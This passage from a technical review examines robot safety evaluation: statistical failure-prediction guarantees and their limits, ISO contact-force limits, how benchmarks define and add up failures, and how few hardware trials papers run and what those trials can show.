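In a second experiment, on simulated robot grasping, the researchers replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its bound because the system now raised an alarm on 90 to 95 percent of the good grasps. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore little evidence of a system's quality without the false alarm rate.

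Calibrating on unsafe situations also requires examples of them. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 for a 5 percent target. If a policy fails once in a thousand runs, collecting 30 natural failures takes about 30,000 runs. Developers can stage failures instead, but then they have to argue that the staged failures are exchangeable with natural ones.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The main alternative in this literature is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which limits the chance of a bad training set from the start. Under this guarantee, the error rate is below a stated limit with high probability over the training data. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) uses a version called PAC-Bayes to train a neural network that predicts when a robot's policy is about to fail.

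Training produces a probability distribution over networks, and the robot draws its network from that distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of training environments, such as rooms with different obstacles. KL measures how far the final distribution is from the one the researchers chose before seeing those environments. The square root is a penalty that grows when there is less data or when the distribution fits it more closely. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 environments for the drone's bound. If δ is 1 percent, the penalty is at least 2.2 percentage points, even with KL at zero. With 50 environments, it would be at least 27 points.

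To compare the two kinds of guarantee, they set up a toy problem in which failure depends partly on something the predictor can't see. They used conformal prediction to build many predictors from different training sets, with a target miss rate of 5 percent. The predictors met the target on average, but many individual ones did not, which is the same effect as the 13.5 percent above. With PAC-Bayes, the designer can make the share of bad training sets as small as desired by lowering δ, but this requires a looser bound or more data.

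When the runs are independent and only one threshold has to be set, the Beta distribution directly shows how to reduce this share, so Farid and colleagues are too pessimistic in calling the reduction "non-trivial" in conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues also overstate how much data the stronger guarantee needs. For a 5 percent miss rate at 95 percent confidence, the general inequality they use would require about 600 unsafe examples, whereas the largest-score rule needs 59. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the designer has to train a whole network, because the same data can both train the network and support the bound.

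The researchers then tested the predictors on a drone avoiding obstacles and an arm grasping mugs. They counted both missed failures and false alarms as errors.

| Hardware test | Trials | Bound on error rate | Errors observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, ordinary obstacles | 15 | 12.8% | 1 (6.7%) |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15 | 15.4% | 2 (13.3%) |
| Arm, strongest policy | 30 | 8.7% | 2 (6.7%) |
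| Arm, middle policy | 30 | 13.0% | 4 (13.3%) |
| Arm, weakest policy | 30 | 14.2% | 4 (13.3%) |

All three drone errors were false alarms, while the arm's predictor missed one failure with the middle policy and one with the weakest. Four of the five results are within the bound, and the fifth would be with one fewer error. But the bounds come from simulated environments, so the theorem does not strictly cover the laboratory trials. Farid and colleagues suggest that the fifth result may exceed the bound because there were few trials and because real camera images differ from simulated ones.

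A predictor can also satisfy a bound on total error while missing many failures. In the toy problem, when one run in eight fails, the predictor with the lowest total error always predicts success, so it misses every failure even though its error rate is only 12.5 percent. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, the first of which is more relevant to safety.

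### Two recent warning systems

Feldman and colleagues address cases where nobody can write down what "unsafe" means. A person watches a robot's runs and stops any that look dangerous. A new state's score is its distance to the nearest state where the person stopped a run, minus its distance to the nearest state from a safe run. The method raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold, chosen so that it misses at most a share ε of future dangerous runs. It uses the same stopping states to define the dangerous region and to set the threshold, which helps when the person has stopped few runs.

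In one test, a neural network steered a simulated quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45. The researchers then fitted the warning system to 30 of the stopped flights and 100 of the safe ones, repeating this for 20 random splits of the flights. The average miss rate on the remaining flights was below the target.

The hardware test used a conventional planning controller. A researcher flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights, and the team set ε to 9.6 percent because 9.6 percent of 52 percent is about 5 percent of all flights. The quadcopter then made 30 real flights, five on each of six routes, with a backup mode that took over when the system predicted danger. It avoided some of the behaviour the researcher had flagged, such as flying through a ladder. The paper gives no miss rate for these flights, so the evidence for the calibrated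 figure comes from simulation.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated a failure monitor on real runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot remotely, so only the monitor was learned. It is a neural network that predicts the next camera images and joint readings, and its uncertainty about them serves as the score.

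The monitor was calibrated on seven normal runs with a target of 85 percent. Because these runs were normal, the guarantee limits false alarms but does not cover missed failures. Over 32 random splits, the monitor passed 87.9 percent of normal test runs, give or take 17.0 points. It also caught 95.1 percent of failures, but this figure comes from only nine failed runs.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test runs may differ in distribution, and mention the small sample as a likely cause. The sample size alone can explain the results. With seven calibration runs and an 85 percent target, the standard method uses the largest calibration score as the threshold, which gives an average coverage of 7/8, or 87.5 percent. If 14 normal runs were split at random into seven for calibration and seven for testing, the coverage measured on the test runs would have a standard deviation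 of about 16 points, even with perfect exchangeability. The results are therefore almost exactly what the theory predicts. They also show how little seven runs can guarantee, since a single calibration set of this size has an 8 percent chance of a true coverage below 70 percent.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The main objection to all these guarantees is that robots rarely operate under constant conditions. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment or the operator undermine the guarantee after deployment. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same weakness, since they assume new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments.

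Feldman and colleagues flew a simulated quadcopter among pillars and calibrated on dangerous flights that all started in one half of the room. As more of the test flights started in the other half, the miss rate rose well above its 5 percent target. When a quarter of the calibration flights started in the other half, the miss rate stayed near the target for every mix of starting points in the test flights. The calibration data had to include each kind of failure but did not have to match the later conditions exactly.

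A robot can also break exchangeability by acting on the warnings. In a test of 50 simulated flights, forbidding the planner from entering states mapped as dangerous reduced collisions only from 52 to 32 percent. The quadcopter took different routes and hit the corners of obstacles, outside the mapped region. Feldman and colleagues point out that the region covers none of the constrained policy's new errors, because the policy cannot enter it. Collisions fell to 14 percent when they instead left the original controller alone until an alarm and then steered towards a recorded safe flight. That is still well above the 5.2 percent expected from the chosen miss rate, assuming the backup never crashes.

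Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, work out how much coverage such changes can cost. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. For K independent calibration runs, coverage falls by at most

K/(K + 1) · (2d − d²)

With 19 runs and a d of 0.1, the guarantee can fall as far as from 95 to 77 percent. Estimating d takes data from the new conditions. Luo and colleagues argue that an engineer who has such data can recalibrate instead, since the method needs so few examples. That is reasonable for measuring stopping distances, but less so if each example is a near-collision in a hospital corridor.

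Barber and colleagues' own remedy is to give recent runs more weight when setting the threshold. Each run might count 0.95 times as much as the one after it. This works if conditions change slowly enough that the heavily weighted runs still resemble the next one. The engineer has to fix the weights in advance and can't confirm from the bound alone that they are good. If older runs lose weight too quickly, no finite threshold can give 95 percent coverage, however long the robot operates. This happens when each run counts only 0.9 times as much as the next, because the weights then never add up to more than nine full runs.

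An older weighting method handles larger changes, such as a move from a bright warehouse to a dim one. Barber and colleagues explain that it requires knowing how much more or less common each situation has become. It also assumes that a given situation still leads to the same outcomes, so it can't correct for worn brakes.

Adaptive methods adjust the threshold during operation. In the version by Gibbs and Candès (2021), the threshold becomes more conservative after each miss and slightly less conservative after each success, so the long-run share of misses approaches the target even if conditions change arbitrarily. The guarantee covers only this long-run average, so the share of misses in the next hour could be higher. The method also has to observe whether each prediction was right. That is practical when predicting where a pedestrian will be in one second, because the robot can soon check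 the prediction, but not when predicting collisions, because the feedback comes only after an accident has happened.

Local methods address a different kind of averaging, across operating conditions. A robot could exceed its threshold on every wet floor and still meet a 95 percent guarantee, if only one run in twenty takes place on a wet floor and it stays within the threshold on all the others. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (Marques and Berenson, 2024) divides the robot's states and actions into regions and calibrates each one separately. This cannot provide a guarantee for every individual state, which earlier work proved impossible with finite data unless the prediction includes every possible outcome.

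They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that crossed slippery patches, with 30 runs in each of four environments. A planner that did not account for errors in its model collided in 30 to 83 percent of runs, depending on the environment. With local calibration, the collision rate was zero in three environments and 3 percent in the fourth. But the calibration data must come from the environment where the robot will operate, and the general guarantee covers only the first step of each plan. Extending it to later steps requires a linear model and further assumptions about the controller.

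Calibration data are easier to collect for single steps than for whole runs, because a robot records its own motion many times a second. With ten regions and a 95 percent coverage target in each, an engineer who scores whole runs would need at least 190 of them. Even with 190, each region's threshold would have a 13.5 percent chance of a true coverage below 90 percent.

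## What counts as a failure, and how are failures added up?

A statistical guarantee bounds how often failures occur, but researchers must first define what counts as a failure. Two teams can report different failure rates for the same robot movements if they set different safety limits or add up violations differently.

### The events that papers count

Roboticists have traditionally used "safety" to refer to physical events. Sinha and colleagues list cars that avoid collisions, arms that don't drop things, humanoids that don't fall, and robots that don't push too hard against the people they work with. Papers may also count emergency stops and times the robot comes closer than a minimum distance. All of these are harder to score from a recording than they seem.

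| Event | A case that two scorers could judge differently |
|---|---|
| Contact | The robot leans on a person for two seconds. That is one contact or, at 50 checks per second, 100. |
| Distance below a threshold | The gripper stays 10 cm from a person, but the pan it carries comes within 2 cm. |
| Excess force | A blow lasts five milliseconds, and the sensor takes a reading every ten. |
| Fall | A humanoid stumbles, and a safety tether holds it up. |
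| Dropped object | A cup slips out of the gripper 1 cm above the table and lands upright. |
| Emergency stop | A nervous operator presses the button when nothing was about to happen. |

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on tasks that require contact, such as grinding a surface, pushing a peg into a hole and massaging a person. It describes limits on the size of the force, how fast it changes, and its impulse, which is the force added up over time. The same contact can exceed one limit and stay within another. A 500 N knock that lasts a hundredth of a second exceeds a peak force limit of 140 N, but its impulse of 5 newton-seconds is within a limit of 20. A steady 50 N push for two seconds stays within the same force limit but exceeds the impulse limit, because its impulse is 100 newton-seconds.

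### What the ISO standards measure

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes numerical limits for contact between people and industrial robots. They first appeared in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO has since moved most of that specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2:2025, whose British edition is BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

The limits apply when a robot may touch people but must not hit or squeeze them too hard. They differ by body region and cover both pressure and force. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), whose institute developed the original requirements, says on its page *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that the permitted strain corresponds either to the point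 where pressure starts to hurt or to the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise.

ISO also distinguishes a body part that the robot has clamped (quasi-static contact) from one that can move away (transient contact). The gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives the force limit for a clamped hand or finger as 140 N, about the weight of a 14 kg object. The 2016 specification allows 280 N for a brief blow to the hand. These figures are in an "informative" annex of the new standard, so they are guidance rather than a requirement, although Robotiq calls them the industry benchmark.

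The standard covers workplaces with adult workers and restricted public access. It excludes service robots and consumer products, so it doesn't apply to a robot that folds laundry in someone's home. As of June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was a final draft awaiting approval, due to replace a 2014 edition. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers machines that must actively balance, was still a committee draft. Even a safe emergency stop is harder to define for these machines, because a humanoid that loses power falls over.

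### One hand, several speed limits

A force limit still has to become a speed limit before an engineer can program it. The 2016 specification offers a simple model for this:

F = v√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

In the formula, F is the contact force, v is the relative speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the masses of the robot and the body part. In *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper with the same name as the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that assessors can reasonably put very different numbers into the formula.

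The specification defines quasi-static contact in two ways, which conflict when a robot pins a hand against a table and backs off within half a second. One passage says contact is quasi-static whenever the body part cannot move away, but a later passage adds that the force has to last for an extended time. The pinned hand meets only the first definition, so an assessor might call the contact transient and use the model for a free hand, with a mass of 0.6 kg. For the four commercial arms in the study, this gave speed limits of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. If the assessor instead sets the hand's mass to infinity because a pinned hand cannot recoil, the limits fall to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s.

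Kirschner and colleagues then drove the robot arms into a force-measuring device at the slower speeds. They skipped the faster speeds for the hand because they expected forces above the device's 500 N maximum. Across four robots and two positions, peak forces ranged from 228 to 427 N. Three of the eight contacts stayed below the 280 N limit. Five would pass if the limit were 300 N, and none would pass at the 140 N limit for a clamped hand. At the same speed, one arm produced 289 N near the centre of its workspace and 228 N further out, so the test position could determine whether it passed.

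They also question pain as a measure, because the onset of pain does not show how badly a contact could injure someone.

### Whether research papers use these limits

Some papers do use the limits. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k and converts each force limit f into a maximum energy, f²/2k. With the specification's stiffness for the hand, 280 N corresponds to about half a joule. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) also bases a controller on the specification.

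Benchmarks for learned policies may set their own limits instead of using the ISO figures. ForesightSafety-VLA, a 2026 benchmark, sets a separate allowable force for each task and cites no ISO standard. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on learned policies use the ISO figures, so these examples show only that both practices exist.

The choice matters because many papers count any touch as a failure, while the ISO approach permits some touching. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) summarises the ISO rule as requiring safety measures either to prevent a collision or to keep its force and pressure below the limits. A robot that brushes against someone in 20 percent of trials might satisfy that rule, while one that touches someone in only one trial in a thousand would break it if that contact crushed a finger.

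### Physical and semantic safety

The contact limits do not cover the harm a robot can do by gently handing peanuts to someone with an allergy. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, which a barrier function can describe. Semantic safety consists of common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are for and who is present. Handing over a whole blueberry is fine for a ten-year-old but dangerous for a one-year-old, even though the arm moves in the same way and applies the same force.

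They describe the two as ends of a spectrum. Semantic hazards depend more on context, and more time tends to pass between the mistake and the harm, so a trial can end before the harm occurs. For example, if a robot leaves a piece of plastic on a warm stove and the trial ends when the gripper opens, the scorer records a success.

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give an example in which even the collision check passes. A robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of a table. The arm can keep well clear of the pitcher and still pull it to the floor. They propose testing this with pairs of trials that differ only in the path of the cord. A robot that moves the lamp the same way in both has not taken the cord into account.

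Some filters handle semantic constraints. Tsai and colleagues describe one that restricted an arm differently depending on whether it carried a dry sponge or a cup of water. They also report 30 trials of a four-legged robot using CORE, a system that works out from camera images where the robot may go. The remaining failures came from misinterpreting the scene or misplacing the boundary. The robot stayed within the boundary it had drawn, so a count of boundary violations would have missed these failures.

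### Finishing the task unsafely

A robot can complete its task and still cause harm along the way. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, measure how often this happens in simulation. They took existing table-top tasks and added hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects nearby and forbidden zones near the edge, creating 66 scenarios across five robot types. They report averages over 50 episodes (trials) for each combination of policy, task and setting.

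The simulator continuously computes a safety margin for each hazard. For force, the margin is the allowed force minus the measured force. For heat, it is the distance to the hot region minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive one is a warning. An episode with at least one violation is an unsafe success if the robot finishes the task and an unsafe failure if it doesn't.

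The paper gives full results for four policies. OpenVLA-OFT is the vision-language-action model that performed poorly when testers disturbed its camera. RDT and Diffusion Policy (DP) generate motions by gradually refining random noise, and ACT imitates demonstrations.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
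| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 12.5% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 25.0% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 29.4% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 37.5% |

DP and ACT have almost equal ordinary success rates, at 34 and 32 percent, but DP committed a violation in 42 percent of episodes and ACT in 49 percent. The unsafe success rate can also mislead when reported alone. It is 10 percent for both RDT and DP, although a larger share of DP's successes were unsafe, and a robot that never completes a task would score zero, the best possible result.

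Lyu and colleagues conclude that stronger policies tend to be safer, and that safety needs better perception and control rather than filters alone. The table supports the first point for these four policies in one simulator. None of the experiments included a filter, so they provide little evidence of how much one would have helped.

One of their examples shows how much the threshold matters. A robot lifts a pot, but its arm briefly crosses a forbidden boundary, so the episode counts as an unsafe success. The robot also spends about 40 percent of the episode in the warning zone for heat, but never gets close enough for a violation. If the benchmark had monitored only heat, the episode would have counted as a safe success. If the designers had set the heat limit where the warning zone begins, that 40 percent would have counted as unsafe.

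The benchmark also computes a cumulative cost, which grows as the margin shrinks within the warning zone. The cost depends on where each zone begins, how steeply the cost rises and how much weight each hazard carries. The paper gives the formula but not these settings, so OpenVLA-OFT's score of 0.18 can be used to rank it against the other three policies but cannot be compared with a cost from another benchmark.

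### What a cost budget permits

Much of reinforcement learning adds up violations using a constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward r, one or more costs c, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With one cost, the task is to find the policy that will

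maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the average over episodes, and d is the budget. If γ is 1 and c is 1 at every step with a collision and 0 otherwise, the budget limits the average number of collision steps per episode.

With γ below 1, later collisions add less to the cost. At γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 adds 0.37 and one at step 300 adds 0.05, so a policy can reduce its measured cost by colliding later.

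A common training method subtracts λc from the reward, where c is the cost. It raises λ while the policy is over the budget d and lowers λ when the policy is under it, so the policy has little reason to stay far below d.

The best policy may choose at random. Suppose a robot has a fast route with ten collisions and a slow route with none, and the budget is an average of one collision per episode. The robot can meet the budget exactly by taking the fast route at random in one episode out of ten. Under the formula, this robot counts the same as one that has a single collision in every episode.

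Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this budget with a hard constraint, such as a limit on motor torque, where exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware.

### The same mean from very different robots

For example, two robots might each run 100 episodes, with a cost of 1 for every violation. One commits a single violation in every episode by lightly touching someone. The other commits 100 violations in one episode and none in the other 99. Both have a total cost of 100 and a mean cost of 1 per episode.

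| Summary | One light contact in every episode | 100 violations in a single episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| Share of episodes without a violation | 0% | 99% |
| Highest cost in one episode | 1 | 100 |
| Mean cost of the worst five episodes | 1 | 20 |

Which robot is safer depends on what happened in the bad episode. If the simulator checks for contact 50 times per second, the 100 violations could be one gentle lean that lasted two seconds, and most people would prefer the robot that leaned. If they were 100 separate blows, most people would prefer the robot that brushes against their sleeve. The cost doesn't record how long each contact lasted or how hard it was.

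The mean is a sensible summary when harm accumulates evenly, as with wear on a gripper. It does not suit injuries, because a hundred touches of 3 N do not cause the same harm as one blow of 300 N.

The share of safe episodes is closer to what a customer wants to know, but it counts a bruise the same as a broken arm. It also falls as episodes get longer, because each extra step is another chance to fail. A per-step guarantee weakens over a long run for the same reason.

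The worst violation is the most relevant figure when a single event could kill someone, provided that the paper measures it in newtons or another physical unit instead of a count. This figure can rise but not fall with more testing, so a team that runs 1,000 episodes will probably report a worse violation than a team that runs 50, even with the same robot. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few percent of episodes, is less sensitive to the number of episodes, but it requires enough of them for a few percent to be a meaningful sample.

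### Counting interventions

All of these figures change if an operator stands by the robot with a stop button. Suppose a policy runs 50 hardware trials. It completes the task in 40 and fails harmlessly in two. The operator stops the other eight because the robot seems about to hit something. The team can truthfully report no collisions, but without the operator there could have been as many as eight, so the collision rate for the policy alone is between 0 and 16 percent.

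The success rate also depends on how the team counts interventions. If the team counts the eight stopped trials as failures, the policy succeeded in 40 of 50 trials, or 80 percent. If the team discards them as invalid, the policy succeeded in 40 of 42, or 95 percent.

Operators differ in how early they press the stop button, so a high count may reflect a cautious person rather than a dangerous robot. The reason for each stop therefore matters as well as the number of stops. Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem in their quadcopter study by defining danger as a human stop, which made the operator's judgement the thing to predict.

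Stopping does not always end the danger. Tsai and colleagues point out that a robot that abandons a task while carrying a full container still has to put it down somewhere safe. A scorer who ends the episode when the robot stops would record a safe failure without knowing whether the container spilled afterward.

### One audit of reporting practice

In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) filled in a report card for nine representative groups of methods from work on large models that several kinds of robot can share. For seven of the nine groups, they could not find counts for safety, intervention and recovery in the main papers or public supplementary material. OpenVLA is a typical example, as its paper reports success rates and describes some recoveries, but Domae and colleagues found no number of stops or interventions.

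The other two groups did not necessarily publish such counts. According to the report card, contact and recovery are outside the model for one group, and touch, force and recovery remain to be dealt with for the other. Neither entry contains a number. Some of the groups combine two systems, so "seven of nine" is not a share of papers.

In a separate exercise, three researchers independently coded 21 systems or groups of methods by the main work that remains before the shared model can run on a new robot. The four options were safety and recovery, handling contact and force, connecting plans to the robot's skills, and aligning the model with the robot's controller. In the final coding, none of the 21 had safety and recovery as its main remaining work.

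All three coders agreed on ten of the 21 groups (47.6 percent), and at least two agreed on 20. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was fairly low at 0.33. Most disagreements concerned the boundary between aligning the controller and handling contact, and the team settled them through discussion and a new priority rule. These agreement figures apply to the 21 groups, not the report card.

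Coders had to choose one main stage for each group, so a system that needed a great deal of safety work could still be placed in another category because it also needed a new controller interface. Domae and colleagues read the zero as a sign that safe stopping and recovery are not yet a central research topic for these models, not as evidence that safety has been solved.

The lack of intervention counts is the stronger finding, but it comes from a small, hand-picked sample of papers about transferring skills between robots. Most of these papers aim to show what a robot can do rather than that it is safe. Papers that claim safety may report interventions more often, but this audit cannot show whether they do.

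### One definition or many

The obvious remedy is for everyone to define failure the same way, and Zhang and colleagues call for standardised measures of force and violations. These would help because authors who set their own threshold can choose one that their robot happens to meet, and readers cannot compare it with another paper's.

No single threshold suits every task. Zhang and colleagues give the instruction "do not exceed 5 N on cable," a limit 28 times lower than the one for a clamped hand. A rule that counts all contact as failure would fail every massage robot. Assessment under the ISO standard covers the whole application, not only the robot, and the standard's introduction contrasts an arm that handles a hot metal bolt with one that handles a large box of paper tissues.

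A common force limit makes much more sense for people than for objects such as cables, cups and blueberries, whose limits have to come from the task. A hand bruises at the same force whether the robot is packing boxes or folding laundry, so authors whose robots work near people could reasonably compare the robots' forces with the ISO limits and explain any departure. They would also need to say whether they treated the hand as free or pinned. Children and frail adults would probably need lower limits, since the industrial standard assumes working adults.

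Even when papers use different limits, they can report their measurements. Kirschner and colleagues published the peak force of each contact, so readers can count how many would pass at 140, 280 or 300 N. If they had published only "three of eight passed", a reader with a different limit would have had to repeat the experiment.

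## How many trials do papers run, and what can that number show?

When a paper reports that no trial exceeded its force limit, readers need to know how many trials there were, even if the paper gives the limit in newtons and publishes every measurement. Ten clean trials and a thousand both give an observed failure rate of zero, but ten are compatible with a robot that exceeds the limit in one trial out of four.

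### Trial counts in published work

The largest audit of trial counts, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), surveyed 113 papers on learned policies for multi-fingered robot hands, 89 of which included tests on a real robot.

| What the 89 papers gave | Papers |
|---|---|
| Number of trials per task or condition | 39 |
| Only a grand total over all tasks and conditions | 24 |
| A count with an unclear basis | 7 |
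| No count | 19 |

A success rate usually refers to one task or condition, so the 39 counts in the first row are the most useful. Their median was 15 trials, and the most common count was 10, which appeared in 16 papers. The grand totals ranged from 12 to 750. A reader cannot put a margin of error on a percentage reported without a count, as in the last row. About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onward gave a count, compared with three fifths of earlier ones, but the counts had not grown since 2024.

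Abuelsamen worked alone and used a language model to help turn the papers into notes. Abuelsamen initially found no trial count for 34 of the 89 papers, then found one for 15 of those after rechecking the notes. Some of the remaining 19 may also report a count. The search also missed relevant work, including a paper that became central to one of the survey's findings. The audit covers the trials behind success rates, not counts of unsafe events, so it cannot show how papers about safety test their robots.

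A smaller survey found similar numbers for vision-language-action models. *PhAIL* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for these models, lists 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested on real robots. These papers typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests.

Both surveys single out one study for its more careful design. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The team ran 50 hardware trials and 200 simulated ones for each policy, task and condition. It tested the policies in random order, and the people running the trials did not know which policy was in control. The team also used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. At the usual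 5 percent threshold, 20 comparisons between equally good policies would produce one false difference on average.

The policies trained on many tasks were more successful and more robust, and learned new tasks from less data. Abuelsamen quotes the team's warning of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

### What a clean record rules out

If a robot causes an unsafe event in a share p of its trials, and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

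(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the trials rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. For more than about 20 trials, the highest failure rate not ruled out is close to 3/n.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (most common count in Abuelsamen's audit) | 25.9% |
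| 15 (median in that audit) | 18.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 (hardware trials per condition in the Toyota study) | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 percent takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. Even a 1 percent rate would be poor for many uses, because a robot that did 100 tasks a day would cause an unsafe event about once a day.

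The same record can produce different bounds, depending on the method. The table uses a one-sided bound, which suits safety because the reader only needs to know how high the failure rate might be. For 20 successes in 20 trials, that bound is 13.9 percent. Gao and colleagues also give a two-sided interval, which for the same record implies a success rate of at least 83.2 percent, or a failure rate of up to 16.8 percent. The Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen uses, gives 16.1 percent. All three methods are valid, so two papers could report different bounds for identical results.

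Researchers often object that hardware trials take too much time and labour. Abuelsamen cites an evaluation of one general-purpose policy that took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human labour, or about two and a half minutes per trial. At that rate, 299 trials of a single condition would take 12 hours, and 2,995 would take three working weeks. Twelve hours seems reasonable for a paper whose main claim is safety, but three weeks is a lot to ask of a university laboratory. Automation can reduce the labour. A test station called AutoEval ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with only three human interventions. However, a test that needs a person to walk past the robot can't run unattended.

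### Zero collisions against two

Suppose a new method has no collisions in 20 trials and an older one has two in 20. A paper could truthfully report that the collision rate fell from 10 percent to zero. But if the methods are equally safe and two of the 40 trials end in a collision, the probability that both belong to the older method is

(20/40) × (19/39) ≈ 24 percent

Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of results, uses this calculation. If chance alone would produce a difference in this direction a quarter of the time, that difference is not evidence that the new method is safer. With 20 trials of each method and no collisions for the new one, the older one would need five collisions for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level.

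Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Suppose a robot collides in 10 percent of trials with an older method and never with a new one. If an experiment runs 20 trials of each, the robot must collide at least five times with the older method for the experiment to detect the difference, and the chance of that is only 4 percent. The other 96 percent of such experiments would miss an important improvement. Raising the power to 80 percent takes 66 trials of each method.

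Comparing methods on rarer events takes far more trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that about 356 trials per policy can distinguish success rates of 60 and 70 percent, but showing that a method cuts the collision rate from 2 to 1 percent takes about 2,300 trials of each method.

Low statistical power is especially misleading when researchers want to show that nothing got worse. Suppose a team removes a safety filter to make its robot faster, runs 20 trials with the filter and 20 without, and finds "no significant difference in collisions." With so few trials, the test would probably not detect an increase in the collision rate from zero to 10 percent.

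### Fifty trials that count as thirteen

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but robot trials usually share objects, starting positions and operators. If a policy misjudges the handle of one mug, it will probably do so in most trials with that mug, so a tenth trial adds little to the first nine.

For example, a team might test five objects with ten trials each. The within-object correlation ρ measures how alike the results for one object are, compared with results for different objects. It is 0 if the object makes no difference and 1 if every trial with the same object ends the same way. With m trials per object and n trials in total, the effective number of independent trials is

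n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 50/3.7, or about 13.5. If none of the 50 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 20 percent rather than 5.8 percent. This bound is only approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average.

More trials with the same objects barely raise the effective number of trials. With 100 trials per object, the team would have 500 trials but an effective number of only 16.3, and no number of repeats could raise it above 16.7. Testing 50 different objects once each would give 50 independent trials for the same work as the original experiment, apart from finding the objects. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but readers can estimate the correlation when a paper publishes results for each object.

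The correlation matters only if the claim extends beyond the objects tested. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), a two-armed robot folded a towel from five starting conditions, ten times each. All ten repeats are useful for a claim about those five conditions, but for a claim about how the robot folds towels in general, the experiment has the same weakness as the one with five objects.

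Gao and colleagues note that operators and continuous operation can also make trials depend on one another. An operator may gradually start putting the cup back in an easier place, and a motor may behave differently once it warms up.

### Five months of foam dice

Google tested how much a robot's results change when its software and learned model stay the same. *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics* (Bose and Kuang, 2021) describes about 33,000 trials, run over more than five months, in which two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another.

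The researchers compared the success rate in each earlier period with a baseline from the last two weeks. If nothing had changed, nearly all the 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. Someone who believed that each period had tested a different model would have concluded that the model from weeks 13 and 14 was the best and the model from weeks 9 and 10 was the worst.

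Bose and Kuang did not trace the drift to one cause, but they list bumps, wear, lighting and battery charge as things that can affect results. They point out that more trials would not have removed the differences. More trials would have narrowed the intervals and made the false differences look more convincing.

When they instead assigned the same trials to groups at random, the differences disappeared. They therefore advise running the old and new policies side by side and choosing between them at random for each trial, so that changes in conditions, such as dimmer afternoon light, affect both equally. If a paper tests its own policy in June and compares it with a baseline measured in March, running more trials does not correct for changes in conditions between the two.

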